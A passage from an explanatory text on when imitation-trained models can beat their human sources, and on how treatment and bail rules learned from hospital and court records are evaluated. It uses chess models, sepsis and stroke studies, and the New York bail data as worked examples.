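| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% |

Copying the majority removes scattered errors but reinforces shared ones, and average accuracy can hide this. If the harder type makes up a fifth of all cases, a single judge is right 64% of the time and the majority vote of eleven judges is right 79% of the time, even though the majority does much worse than a single judge on the hard cases. Goldberg quotes an earlier textbook's warning that a model of judges will share any misconceptions they have in common.

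The gain also depends on how independent the judges' mistakes are. If three judges are each right 70% of the time but always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also right 70% of the time.

A majority also doesn't always beat its best member. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two are right 60%, the majority is right 79% of the time, and the analyst would do better to copy the best judge alone. The average of all 29 ratings from Goldberg's psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, above the typical psychologist's 0.28 but below the best one's 0.39. Modelling that average didn't improve the correlation, probably because averaging had already removed most of the noise.

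### Chess players and the most likely move

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to modern generative models in *Transcendence*. They call it "transcendence" when a model trained only to imitate does better than every expert who produced its data.

They first prove that plain imitation can't outperform the best expert if every expert is equally likely to have handled any given case. A perfect imitator then chooses each action with the experts' average probability, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best. An imitator of the three judges, who are each right 70% of the time, is also right 70% of the time.

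The result changes if the imitator favours the most common choice. Designers control this with a setting called temperature, τ. In its usual form, it changes each probability p(a) to:

p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ p(b)^(1/τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. If three moves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, lowering τ to 0.5 changes them to 66%, 24% and 11%. When τ is close to zero, the model almost always picks the most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote.

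Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on written records of human games from the chess site Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character of a record without being given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model's training data included only players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program.

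At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players below 1500 did not surpass that rating. In games played by the below-1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. By Stockfish's estimate, the average chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points, but in some positions it rose by more than five. This fits the idea that weaker players often choose reasonable moves and then blunder badly, and that different players blunder in different ways.

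Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but the same may not be true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. In positions common enough to compare, players' moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose. But with only three models, this is weak evidence. A limit on how well a small model can play without the board position as input could produce the same pattern.

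### Other ways to surpass the sources

Voting is one of three ways that a model can outperform the people it copies, according to Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They call it skill denoising, and they call the other two skill selection and skill generalisation. They tested all three with language models trained on text that simulated experts wrote about a fictional world, so that they could control exactly what each expert knew.

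In the denoising experiment, each expert got a random set of facts wrong. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. The experts' wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities, so the right answer was still the most common one. Experts this inaccurate would be outvoted by their own errors on a yes-or-no choice, such as whether a doctor should treat a patient, because all the wrong answers would be the same.

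Skill selection works even when most people share a misconception, provided that those who know better handle more of the relevant cases. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of heart and lung patients, and a specialist in each field. Each patient can have one of two treatments, and the same treatment is right for everyone with the same disease. The specialists choose correctly for 80% of patients in their own field and 10% in the other. The share of correct choices depends on who sees whom:

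| Who decides | Patients assigned at random | 80% see the right specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Either specialist, for all patients | 45% | 45% |
| Copy that keeps the recorded proportions | 45% | 66% |
| Copy that takes the most common choice | 0% | 100% |

With good referrals, even a copy that makes each choice as often as it appears in the records beats both specialists. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't apply here because it assumes that all experts are equally likely to handle any given case. In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, each expert knew only 10% of the facts, or even 1%, but wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough of these experts, the model got almost every fact right.

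Skill generalisation means answering questions that no single expert could answer, by combining what several of them know. One expert might know where a person was born, and another which language people speak there. These questions were much harder, and the model answered 34% of them correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Letting it write out the intermediate fact raised accuracy to over 60%, but that turns the problem into two questions that individual experts can answer. The combined course of treatment for the two-step disease also joined two doctors' strengths, but there the outcomes showed which part of each doctor's practice to keep.

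### Weighting people by estimated skill

If some people decide better than others, an imitator should give their choices more weight. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, try to estimate who is better without using outcomes. They assume that each person's record mixes good and bad behaviour:

ρᵢ(s, a) = αᵢ ρ_good(s, a) + (1 − αᵢ) ρ_bad(s, a)

Here ρᵢ(s, a) is how often action a in state s appears in person i's record, and αᵢ is that person's skill. Everyone draws on the same good and bad behaviour and differs only in how much of each they show. The algorithm estimates the skills and a score f(s, a), the probability that a recorded step is good, by alternating between them:

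1. Start with random guesses for everyone's skill.
2. Train a classifier to guess who took each recorded step. Given the current skill estimates, a formula converts its answers into scores, so steps typical of skilled people score highly.
3. Label every step with a score above 0.5 as good, and set each person's skill to the share of their steps with that label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If everyone ends up with nearly the same skill, start again with new guesses.
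5. Ask an expert to check a few labels, and reverse them all if most are wrong.

Suppose two people supply equal amounts of data, with true skills of 90% and 10%, and no step appears in both the good and the bad behaviour. The classifier then learns that a good step has a 90% chance of coming from the first person and a bad step a 10% chance. If the algorithm starts with skills of 70% and 30%, its formula is:

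chance that the first person took the step = 0.3 + 0.4f

The closest it can get to 90% is f = 1, and the closest to 10% is f = 0. All the labels are correct, and counting them gives the correct skills of 90% and 10% after one round.

If the initial guesses are 30% and 70%, the formula becomes 0.7 − 0.4f and every label is reversed. The algorithm then rates the worse person as the better one. This answer fits the record as well as the correct one does, so only the expert's check in step 5 can correct it.

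Pan and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, with six demonstrators that mixed steps from a fully trained policy and a partly trained one. When skills ranged from 10% to 90%, the average error in estimated skill was below half a percentage point. When they ranged from 5% to 15%, the method overestimated all six. On a walking task, for example, it estimated skills of 18% to 29%, but still ranked the demonstrators correctly.

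The final policies did far better than plain imitation. On a four-legged robot with low-skilled demonstrators, the average reward was 5,932, compared with 1,473 for behaviour cloning. But the robot then practised in the simulator with the scores as its reward, which would be impossible with logged data alone. Pan and colleagues also told the algorithm what share of the data was good. Setting that share at 20% instead of the true 10% cut the reward to 1,757.

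### When the estimates measure something else

The method can identify skill only if people differ in it. If everyone were equally skilled, knowing who took a step would not help us judge it. Some steps must also be clearly good and others clearly bad. Most importantly, people's records must differ mainly in skill, which is doubtful in a hospital.

In the two-doctor hospital, Doctor A treated 80% of his patients and Doctor B treated 20% of hers, regardless of severity. The algorithm could explain their records perfectly by labelling treatment good for every patient and giving A a skill of 80% and B a skill of 20%, or by labelling it bad for every patient and swapping the skills. In fact, each doctor chose correctly for half of their patients. Checking a few labels wouldn't help much, because an expert would approve of treatment for a severe patient and reject it for a mild one.

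The classifier also uses the patient's condition to predict who made the decision. If one doctor sees sicker patients, the algorithm can wrongly treat that difference as a difference in skill.

ILEED, an earlier method that Pan and colleagues describe, instead assumes that poor choices are random, so people who choose more consistently appear more skilled. Goldberg's data give reason to be cautious about judging skill by consistency, because how well a linear formula predicted a psychologist's ratings was unrelated to the psychologist's accuracy. Agreement with the group wasn't a reliable guide either, since models of psychologists who differed from the group tended to be much better or much worse than the rest.

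Checking a small number of decisions against known answers can show who is right more often, which agreement and consistency can't. If one person is right 70% of the time and another 60%, about 180 checked decisions from each make the gap twice its standard error. Hospital records seldom contain such answers, because they show only what followed the treatment the doctor chose. Ranking doctors by their patients' recovery would again penalise those who see the sickest patients, unless the records include a good measure of severity.

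## Evidence from hospital records

Researchers who learn a treatment rule from hospital records usually have to evaluate it on records too, because they can't simply try it on patients. Much of this work concerns sepsis, the life-threatening reaction to infection that MedGym simulates. Sepsis can make blood pressure fall dangerously low, and doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that the right balance between the two is still debated. Doctors therefore treat similar patients differently, which lets an algorithm compare the outcomes.

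### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of both treatments. They trained it on about 17,000 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital, and tested it on about 79,000 admissions to other American hospitals. It works as follows:

- Software divides each stay into four-hour blocks and assigns the patient's condition in each block to one of 750 clusters, which serve as the states.
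- Five levels of fluid and five levels of vasopressor make 25 possible actions.
- A patient who survives earns a reward of +100, and one who dies earns −100.
- The algorithm counts how often each action leads from one state to another, then solves the Bellman equation for the best policy.

The learned policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' practice under weighted (self-normalised) importance sampling. Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality in the second database was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the recommended doses.

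The second result sounds persuasive, but a useless rule can produce the same pattern. Suppose a drug has no effect at any dose, and doctors mostly give low doses to mild patients and high doses to severe ones:

| Patients | Low dose | Of whom died | High dose | Of whom died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 400 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| Severe | 100 | 40 | 400 | 160 |
| All | 500 | 80 (16%) | 500 | 170 (34%) |

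Patients whose treatment matched the rule "give everyone the low dose" died about half as often as the others, even though the rule ignores differences between patients and the dose does not affect survival. Comparing patients of equal severity would remove this error only if the record measures severity well. Even with 750 clusters, two patients in the same cluster may look quite different to the doctor at the bedside.

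Importance sampling adjusts for the recorded state, but few patients' recorded treatments match the policy's choices through a long series of four-hour blocks, so the estimate of the policy's value depends on very few patients.

Later sepsis studies have often used similar measures. *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records* (2024) trained its model on 16,744 admissions and, according to Rhee, evaluated it by matching. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026), which also uses 25 actions, reports how often its policy agrees with the doctors, alongside measures of policy quality and safety. Agreement measures how closely the policy imitates the doctors, so it doesn't show whether the policy is better than they are.

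A model can also seem sensible because it continues what earlier doctors were doing. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) tested two sepsis models on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, without retraining them. In an audit of how much each model relies on past actions, MedDT had a sensitivity of 0.10, higher than on its original data. The study's own model, which relies more on changes in the patient's physiology, had a sensitivity of 0.01. This suggests that the study's model would transfer better to a hospital with different treatment practices, but it doesn't show that the model's doses would save more patients.

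Moving a model to another department can also be difficult. *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used the AI Clinician to examine whether emergency-department data are adequate for such models. Clinicians make important treatment decisions there, but a newly arrived patient may not have the test results that an intensive-care model uses. If software fills in the missing values, the model can still recommend a treatment, but the recommendation may be for a state the patient is not in.

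In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) checked the AI Clinician against four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment. Such a check can expose dangerous advice without an estimate of the policy's value. But a policy could avoid all four hazards and still be no better than current practice.

### When to start vasopressin

OVISS, a more recent and narrower study, examined when to start vasopressin in septic shock. Doctors usually give norepinephrine first and may add vasopressin as a second drug, but they disagree about when. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied 14,453 patients who were already receiving norepinephrine. They developed a rule for when to add vasopressin on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals, and evaluated it on another 628 patients from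 those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 other hospitals.

Each hour, for up to five days, the rule decides whether to start vasopressin. In the external hospitals, it would have started the drug in far more patients and at an earlier stage of illness:

| When vasopressin starts | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who get it | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
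| Median hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Median organ-failure score | 9 | 7 |

The rule's reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points per patient higher than that of the doctors' practice, with a 95% interval of 15 to 52. The difference was 15 points for the held-out Californian patients alone, with an interval of −48 to 129.

These points are hard to translate into lives. *OVISS*, a review on The Bottom Line, a website about intensive-care research, lists a penalty of 20 points for death, one point for each hour survived, and further points for improvements in blood pressure, lactate, organ function and norepinephrine dose. About 41% of the external patients died, so preventing every death would save only about eight points per patient in death penalties. Most of a 31-point gain would have to come from the other items.

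Some of those items have odd effects. The Bottom Line points out that a patient who moves to a ward after 24 hours gets the same total for survival as one who dies after 44 hours (44 − 20 = 24). Each patient's data also end at recovery from shock, so someone who recovers in a day collects fewer hourly points than someone who stays in shock for five days. The results were no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues weighted every component of the reward equally, or when they used two-hour blocks.

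Another concern is the overlap between the rule's recommendations and the doctors' care. Doctors started vasopressin in 2,362 patients for whom the rule also recommended it, but only 338 of them (14%) got it in the hour the rule recommended. If all 2,362 were external patients, the published totals imply that the rule would not have given the drug to about 510 others who never got it. Care would then have matched the rule from beginning to end in only about 850 of the 10,217 patients (8%). The Bottom Line adds that the learning method could choose, without penalty, actions that doctors had never taken in a given state.

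### Why matching the rule is not the same as benefiting from it

The other main result of OVISS was that the adjusted odds of death were 19% lower when the doctor's decision in a given hour matched the rule than when it didn't (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). Kalimouttou and colleagues weighted the data to adjust for recorded differences between patients.

Hidden differences in care could produce this result even if early vasopressin had no effect. Suppose attentive teams treat half of 1,000 patients. These teams start vasopressin early more often and also give other useful care that the record omits. Because of that other care, 34% of their patients die, compared with 46% of the rest.

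| Team | Early vasopressin | Of whom died | No early vasopressin | Of whom died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 300 | 102 | 200 | 68 |
| Others | 100 | 46 | 400 | 184 |
| All | 400 | 148 (37%) | 600 | 252 (42%) |

The odds ratio for early vasopressin is 0.81, the same as in OVISS. But a hospital that ordered early vasopressin for every patient would not save any lives, because giving the drug earlier would not make its teams more attentive.

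Kalimouttou and colleagues list vigilance among the ways the rule might improve outcomes. But if closer monitoring explains the lower mortality, that is a reason to monitor patients closely, not to follow the rule. When they added hospital and intensive-care unit characteristics to the analysis of the largest external data set, the odds ratio was 0.87, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.01.

They also calculated an E-value, which measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result. It was 1.46, so a hidden factor could remove the association if it made matching care 1.46 times as likely and death 1.46 times less likely. By the same formula, a confounder with a strength of about 1.27 would be enough to make the interval include no effect. These are modest strengths for intensive care, where the record omitted the source of infection, how soon doctors controlled it,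 and what they saw at the bedside.

Another test was whether matching care was associated with dying in an odd rather than an even block of time, which no treatment should affect. There was no significant association (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). This makes some errors in the analysis less likely, but the test could not detect the effect of attentive care, which would reduce deaths in odd and even blocks alike.

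Three simpler rules did worse than the doctors in the same analysis, so OVISS did not make every rule look good. However, these rules wait for high lactate, a high norepinephrine dose or prolonged low blood pressure before starting treatment. Unrecorded severity could therefore make them look worse than they are, which it wouldn't do to a rule that starts early.

Randomised trials of vasopressin have not found a significant fall in mortality, according to The Bottom Line. They didn't test the timing that OVISS recommends, so they don't refute it. One trial, VASST, suggested a benefit in less severe shock, but the evidence that the drug's effect differed between mild and severe cases was weak (p = 0.10). Early vasopressin is reasonable to test, but the odds ratio of 0.81 doesn't estimate how many patients the rule would save.

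### A gain that disappeared in a stroke registry

Outcomes such as death and disability depend heavily on how ill patients are when they arrive. Rhee used Korean stroke records to examine what happens when such outcomes serve as the reward. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted since April 2018. The decisions were about drugs to prevent further strokes, mostly combinations of antiplatelets, anticoagulants and statins.

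The outcome was disability after three months, measured on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from zero (no symptoms) to six (death). The standard reward was the negative of the score divided by six, with a bonus for a very good recovery and an extra penalty for death. A second version added a penalty for getting worse in the first three days. Rhee trained policies with conservative Q-learning and used fitted Q-evaluation to compare their estimated value with the doctors'.

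He then "residualised" the reward by removing baseline prognosis from it. A model predicted each patient's disability from 743 facts that didn't include treatment, and the new reward was the difference between actual and predicted disability. The model explained 70% of the variation in disability, which shows how much of the original reward reflected patients' condition on arrival.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
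|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Three-month disability, prognosis removed | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and early worsening, prognosis removed from both | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year, prognosis removed | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

Even the apparent gain of 0.0101 was tiny, about 0.06 of a point on the Rankin scale, where one point corresponds to 0.167. The p-values probably overstate the certainty, because they were calculated as if the 15 training runs were independent, when the runs used overlapping groups of patients.

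Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding. The reward contains information about how ill patients were to begin with, and some of this is wrongly counted as a benefit of treatment. He argues that an E-value cannot detect the problem, because it concerns factors missing from the record, and baseline severity is recorded. The gain of +0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally suggest a very robust result.

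But that number isn't comparable with the 1.46 from OVISS. Rhee calculated it from the ratio of the gain to its standard error, so a very small gain has a high E-value if the estimate is precise. With a different assumption about the standard error, the same gain has an E-value of 302.

### Can residualising remove a real benefit?

A made-up example shows both what residualising fixes and what it can damage. Suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery by ten points for everyone, but doctors give it mostly to mild patients:

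| Patients | Number | Recovered | Average for that severity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, treated | 400 | 90% | 88% | +2 |
| Mild, untreated | 100 | 80% | 88% | −8 |
| Severe, treated | 100 | 50% | 42% | +8 |
| Severe, untreated | 400 | 40% | 42% | −2 |

An analyst who ignores severity finds 82% recovery among treated patients and 48% among untreated ones, a gap of 34 points. Residualising reduces the gap to 6.4 points. It removes all the confounding, but also 36% of the real benefit, because the average for mild patients already includes the benefit of the drug that most of them received.

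An analyst who compares patients of the same severity gets the right answer of ten points with either reward. This follows from a general formula. If f(X) is the predicted disability, residualising changes the value of any policy π to:

V_new(π) = V_old(π) + E[f(X)]/6

The added term depends only on patients' condition before treatment, so it is the same for the doctors and the learned policy and cancels when we compare them. Residualising would therefore not change the comparison between two fixed policies if the evaluation were perfect. If it changes the comparison a lot, either the evaluation did not adjust properly for severity or the new reward led the algorithm to a different policy. Reward-embedded confounding is then better understood as a sign of poor adjustment for recorded facts than as a separate kind of confounding.

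The three-month comparisons are also hard to interpret because the residualised reward drops the bonus for good recovery and the extra penalty for death. The one-year comparison is easier to interpret because only the subtraction of prognosis changes, and there the gain disappeared completely. Rhee also tested removing prognosis from three-month disability but not from the penalty for early worsening. The estimate fell from +0.0101 to −0.0065, which would make the learned policy worse than the doctors. Because the estimate's sign depends on the details of the reward, it isn't a sound basis for treating patients.

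Rhee estimates that residualising could hide at most 27% of any real effect of statins, and in tests with artificial data it hid 24% to 26%. Allowing for this raises the three-month estimate from +0.0033 to +0.0045, still less than 3% of a Rankin point. But these calculations assume that treatment helps everyone equally. Residualising could hide more of the effect when treatment helps some patients more than others, which is when a learned policy is most useful.

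A separate analysis, which did not use reinforcement learning, modelled outcomes with and without statins. Residualising reduced the estimated benefit by 75%, from about 0.21 to 0.05 of a Rankin point, and the remainder was still statistically significant. But a subgroup table, also in Rhee's preprint, gives an overall effect of only 0.006 before residualising, apparently for the same patients. That discrepancy makes it hard to rely on this analysis as confirmation.

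### Rhee's checklist

Rhee turns his experience into six checks for studies of this kind:

1. Estimate the policy's value by fitted Q-evaluation. If the direct estimate from the learned Q-function is at least twice as large, don't interpret it alone.
2. Check that the effective sample size for importance sampling is at least 10% of the data.
3. Calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain the gain.
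4. Remove baseline prognosis from the reward and repeat the evaluation.
5. Try to confirm the result with other methods of causal analysis.
6. Check whether findings for subgroups and hospitals remain stable.

The first check guards against relying on direct Q-values, which were 5 to 131 times as large as the fitted Q-evaluation estimates in the stroke data. To illustrate the danger, Rhee suggests that published gains of 0.10 to 0.32 might shrink to between 0.001 and 0.003, although he calls this speculative.

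The three prominent studies he reviews, including the AI Clinician, reported neither fitted Q-evaluation nor the last three checks. According to his table, two used weighted importance sampling and the third used matching, so the 5-to-131-fold range doesn't measure how far their results were inflated. Rhee's study relies on fitted Q-evaluation because it fails the second check. Its effective sample size was 0.21% with the standard reward and 2.5% with the residualised one.

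The checklist is sensible, but nobody has validated it on other data. The study is a preprint from a single registry, and its author works for JLK, a medical AI company, although a null result does little to promote such a company's products. The hospitals were large referral centres that mostly followed the guidelines, which left little room for improvement. Because 98.3% of the recorded facts were the same at both decisions, reinforcement learning was also unlikely to outperform simpler methods on this data.

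### Departing from practice only where it seems to matter

A study of loop diuretics, which remove excess fluid from the body, shows how to reduce some of these problems. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied 36,570 stays at a Michigan hospital. They learned a daily yes-or-no treatment rule from 2015–2018 admissions and evaluated it on 2019 admissions.

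The method sorts patients into 60 states and leaves the decision to doctors in the 36 where the choice seems to make little difference. In another 22, the rule recommends what most doctors did. It departs from the majority in only two states, where it always recommends diuretics and doctors gave them about a third of the time. The effective sample size was 47% with the option of deferring to doctors, but no policy reached 10% without it.

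| Patients in 2019 | Stays | Mortality, doctors | Estimated mortality, rule | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,805 | 6.2% | 5.7% | 0.5 points (0.0 to 1.1) |
| Stays that included either of the two states | 2,152 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.6 points (0.4 to 2.8) |

The two estimated reductions amount to about 35 and 34 deaths, so almost all of the gain comes from stays that included those two states. Patients in these states were slightly older and had mild kidney impairment, which may explain why doctors hesitated. A 42% relative fall in mortality seems large for a change in diuretic treatment, and unrecorded reasons for withholding the drug could account for some of it.

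Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) used expert judgement as well as records in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*. Their model recommends hourly insulin doses on the first day after heart surgery. Blood glucose responds to insulin within hours, so the effect of a dose is easier to observe than a drug's effect on later survival or disability.

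The researchers trained 200 models and chose the one whose estimated reward had the highest lower confidence limit on their internal test patients. The chosen model's estimated reward exceeded the doctors' by 1.29 on those patients but by only 0.39 on patients from other hospitals. Some of the difference is probably because the researchers used the same internal patients to choose the model and to evaluate it, though the hospitals also had different patients.

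Two endocrinologists then recommended doses for 20 patients after seeing their full records, including what happened to their glucose. On the ten internal patients, the model's doses differed from the experts' by 0.90 units on average, compared with 1.97 for the doctors who had treated them. On the ten external patients, the average difference was 1.90 units for the model and 2.24 for the treating doctors. Two other specialists, who didn't know which doses came from the model, rated its advice at least as highly as that of human clinicians for safety, effectiveness and acceptability.

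This evaluation can reveal dangerous or impractical advice even when the record has no matching treatment. But it measures only expert opinion, because no patient received the model's doses.

### What a score from records can establish

Records can be enough to reject a claim. If a gain disappears when the analyst changes the reward or the length of a time block, the data don't support it. Importance sampling can't provide a reliable score when the effective sample size is very small. Records can also show where doctors disagree and which disagreements might matter. But passing every check doesn't prove a benefit, because the same unmeasured factor can bias all the estimators. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, concludes that most such recommendations should count as hypotheses rather than prescriptions.

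A precise hypothesis can greatly reduce the number of patients a trial needs. A conventional trial with 80% power would need more than 30,000 people in each arm to detect the estimated half-percentage-point fall in mortality among all of Lee and colleagues' patients. A trial limited to stays that include the two disputed states would need about 1,800 in each arm if mortality falls from 3.8% to 2.2%, as estimated, or about 8,000 if the fall is half as large.

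## Evidence from cases assigned to different decision-makers

Some records resemble an unplanned experiment. In many courts, the judge who hears a case depends on who is on duty that day, and some judges release far more defendants than others. Similar defendants therefore get different decisions for reasons unrelated to them. Economists call a study based on such differences a leniency design. Leniency is how often a decision-maker grants the treatment, such as release, to comparable cases. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Leniency Designs*, also mention doctors, patent examiners, child-welfare investigators and loan officers.

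### Two judges and a coin toss

Suppose a court assigns 2,000 defendants to two judges by coin toss, and each judge gets 1,000. The outcome is whether a defendant misses a court date, which only released defendants can do.

| Judge | Released | Jailed | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 800 | 200 | 120 |
| Strict | 600 | 400 | 60 |

With chance variation left out, the coin toss gives both judges the same mix of defendants, even in ways that the record omits. The lenient judge's 200 extra releases must then account for her 60 extra missed dates:

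(12% − 6%) / (80% − 60%) = 30%

The defendants on whom the judges disagree would therefore miss court 30% of the time if released. Among everyone released, 180 of 1,400 (12.9%) missed court. An analyst who used that lower figure to predict the effect of the strict judge becoming more lenient would expect fewer than half the missed court dates that would occur.

The judge's identity is the instrument in this calculation, which requires judges who differ in leniency and three further conditions:

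- Random assignment: which judge gets a case has nothing to do with how the defendant would behave. This is often plausible among cases heard in the same courthouse at the same time.
- Exclusion: judges affect the outcome only through the decision under study. If the strict judge also sent defendants reminders of their court dates, the 30% would partly reflect the reminders.
- Monotonicity: the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge releases. The judges rank defendants in the same order and differ only in where they draw the line.

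Monotonicity is a demanding condition. Suppose the lenient judge is unusually hard on drug cases. She releases 300 people whom the strict judge would jail, and 66 of them (22%) miss court. She also jails 100 people whom he would release, and six of them (6%) would miss court if released. The table stays the same and the formula still gives 30%, which is higher than the true rate in either group.

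### Outcomes that exist only for some decisions

The records used to learn a bail rule also lack outcomes for defendants whom judges jailed, so we can't tell whether those defendants would have come to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem ("label" is the machine-learning term for a recorded outcome). D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the problem arises because the data for judging a new system come from the decision system it is supposed to improve.

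In bail cases, the outcome is missing only when a rule would release someone whom the judge jailed, since we don't know whether that person would have missed court. If the rule would jail someone whom the judge released, we know that this person would not miss court.

Accurate predictions for released defendants don't show that a rule would improve decisions, because any improvement also depends on how well judges already decide. Even a poor model could help judges who decided by coin toss, but an excellent one couldn't help judges who already ranked defendants perfectly.

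### Bail decisions in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those missed a court date. The paper calls missed court dates "crime" for convenience, so its main results on crime in New York are mostly about missed court dates.

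The researchers set aside 203,338 cases for a final check. They trained a model on 80% of the rest to predict a defendant's risk of missing court from the current charge, criminal record and age, and tested it on the other 20%. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court, compared with the model's prediction of 62.6%.

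The judges may have failed to see how risky these people were, or they may have known and thought jail was too harsh. To tell these explanations apart, Kleinberg and colleagues compared whom lenient and stricter judges jail. If judges rank defendants by risk, a stricter judge should jail the riskiest of the people a lenient judge would release.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" compares judges who worked in the same borough and courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week, and sorts them into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants. Compared with that group, the release rate was 6.6 percentage points lower in the second most lenient group and 22.3 points lower in the strictest.

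### Contraction

Their method of comparing judges with an algorithm, which researchers call contraction, has four steps:

1. Take the defendants whom the most lenient judges released.
2. Rank them by predicted risk.
3. Jail them on paper, starting with the riskiest, until the jailing rate matches that of a stricter group of judges.
4. Count the missed court dates among those still free, and compare the result with the stricter judges' record.

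Suppose the algorithm picks out 120 high-risk people among the 800 people the lenient judge released in the two-judge court, and 60 of those 120 missed court. The next 80 people missed 20 court dates, and the remaining 600 missed 40.

| Who decides | Jailed | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 200 | 120 |
| Strict judge | 400 | 60 |
| Lenient judge, then algorithm jails 200 more | 400 | 40 |
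| Lenient judge, then algorithm jails 120 more | 320 | 60 |

The algorithm can jail as many people as the strict judge with 20 fewer missed court dates, or jail 80 fewer people with the same number of missed dates. The outcomes for everyone it releases are known, because it releases only people the lenient judge also released.

In New York, the results relative to the most lenient group were:

| Stricter judges | Extra jailing | Fall in missed dates | Fall if algorithm jails as many | Extra jailing if algorithm matches judges' fall |
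|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient group | 6.6 points | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 points |
| Average of all four stricter groups | 13.0 points | 18.7% | 32.9% | 6.3 points |

The second group of judges could have drawn all the additional defendants they jailed from the riskiest 12%. Only a third came from there, and the rest had lower predicted risk. A high bar for jailing does not easily explain this on its own, because the stricter judges jailed many low-risk people while releasing riskier ones.

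### What the lenient judges may have seen

Random assignment justifies the conclusion that a lenient judge and the algorithm together would do better than a strict judge, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the algorithm. The lenient judge may notice useful things in the courtroom, such as relatives who have come to support the defendant. If so, she has already screened the people the algorithm ranks, and the algorithm might do worse with another judge's cases.

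Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also need to assume that, among released defendants with the same predicted risk, the true average risk is the same whether the judge was lenient or strict. To check this, they trained a model only on people released by the most lenient judges and used it to predict outcomes for those released by other judges. If the lenient judges had special insight, the other judges' defendants should have missed court more often than predicted. The predictions were about right for every group.

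The check is reassuring, but it could miss useful private information that judges have. Strict judges jail more people, so if all judges have some of this information, the people whom strict judges release should be safer than predicted. But if lenient judges have greater insight, that could offset the difference, and the predictions would still look correct.

Kleinberg and colleagues also compared the same judge's decisions at different times and places. If a judge released more people than usual because of reassuring facts missing from the record, those people should have missed court less often than the model predicted. They found no such pattern.

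Chance could also affect how judges were sorted into groups. Each comparison set averaged 909 cases and 12.9 judges, or roughly 70 cases per judge, so chance alone gives a judge's release rate a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Some judges may have been classed as lenient because they happened to get safer defendants. Defendants' recorded characteristics didn't vary systematically with leniency, so any such effect is probably small.

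### Releasing people whom judges jailed

Contraction can only jail defendants whom judges had released. Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a policy in which the algorithm ranks all defendants and releases those with the lowest predicted risk, including some whom judges had jailed. For those whom judges had jailed, they filled in the outcomes of similar defendants whom judges had released.

If judges always followed the algorithm, missed court dates would fall by 24.7% with the release rate unchanged. Alternatively, with missed court dates unchanged, the share of defendants in jail would fall from 26.4% to 15.4%. In practice, judges often override such advice.

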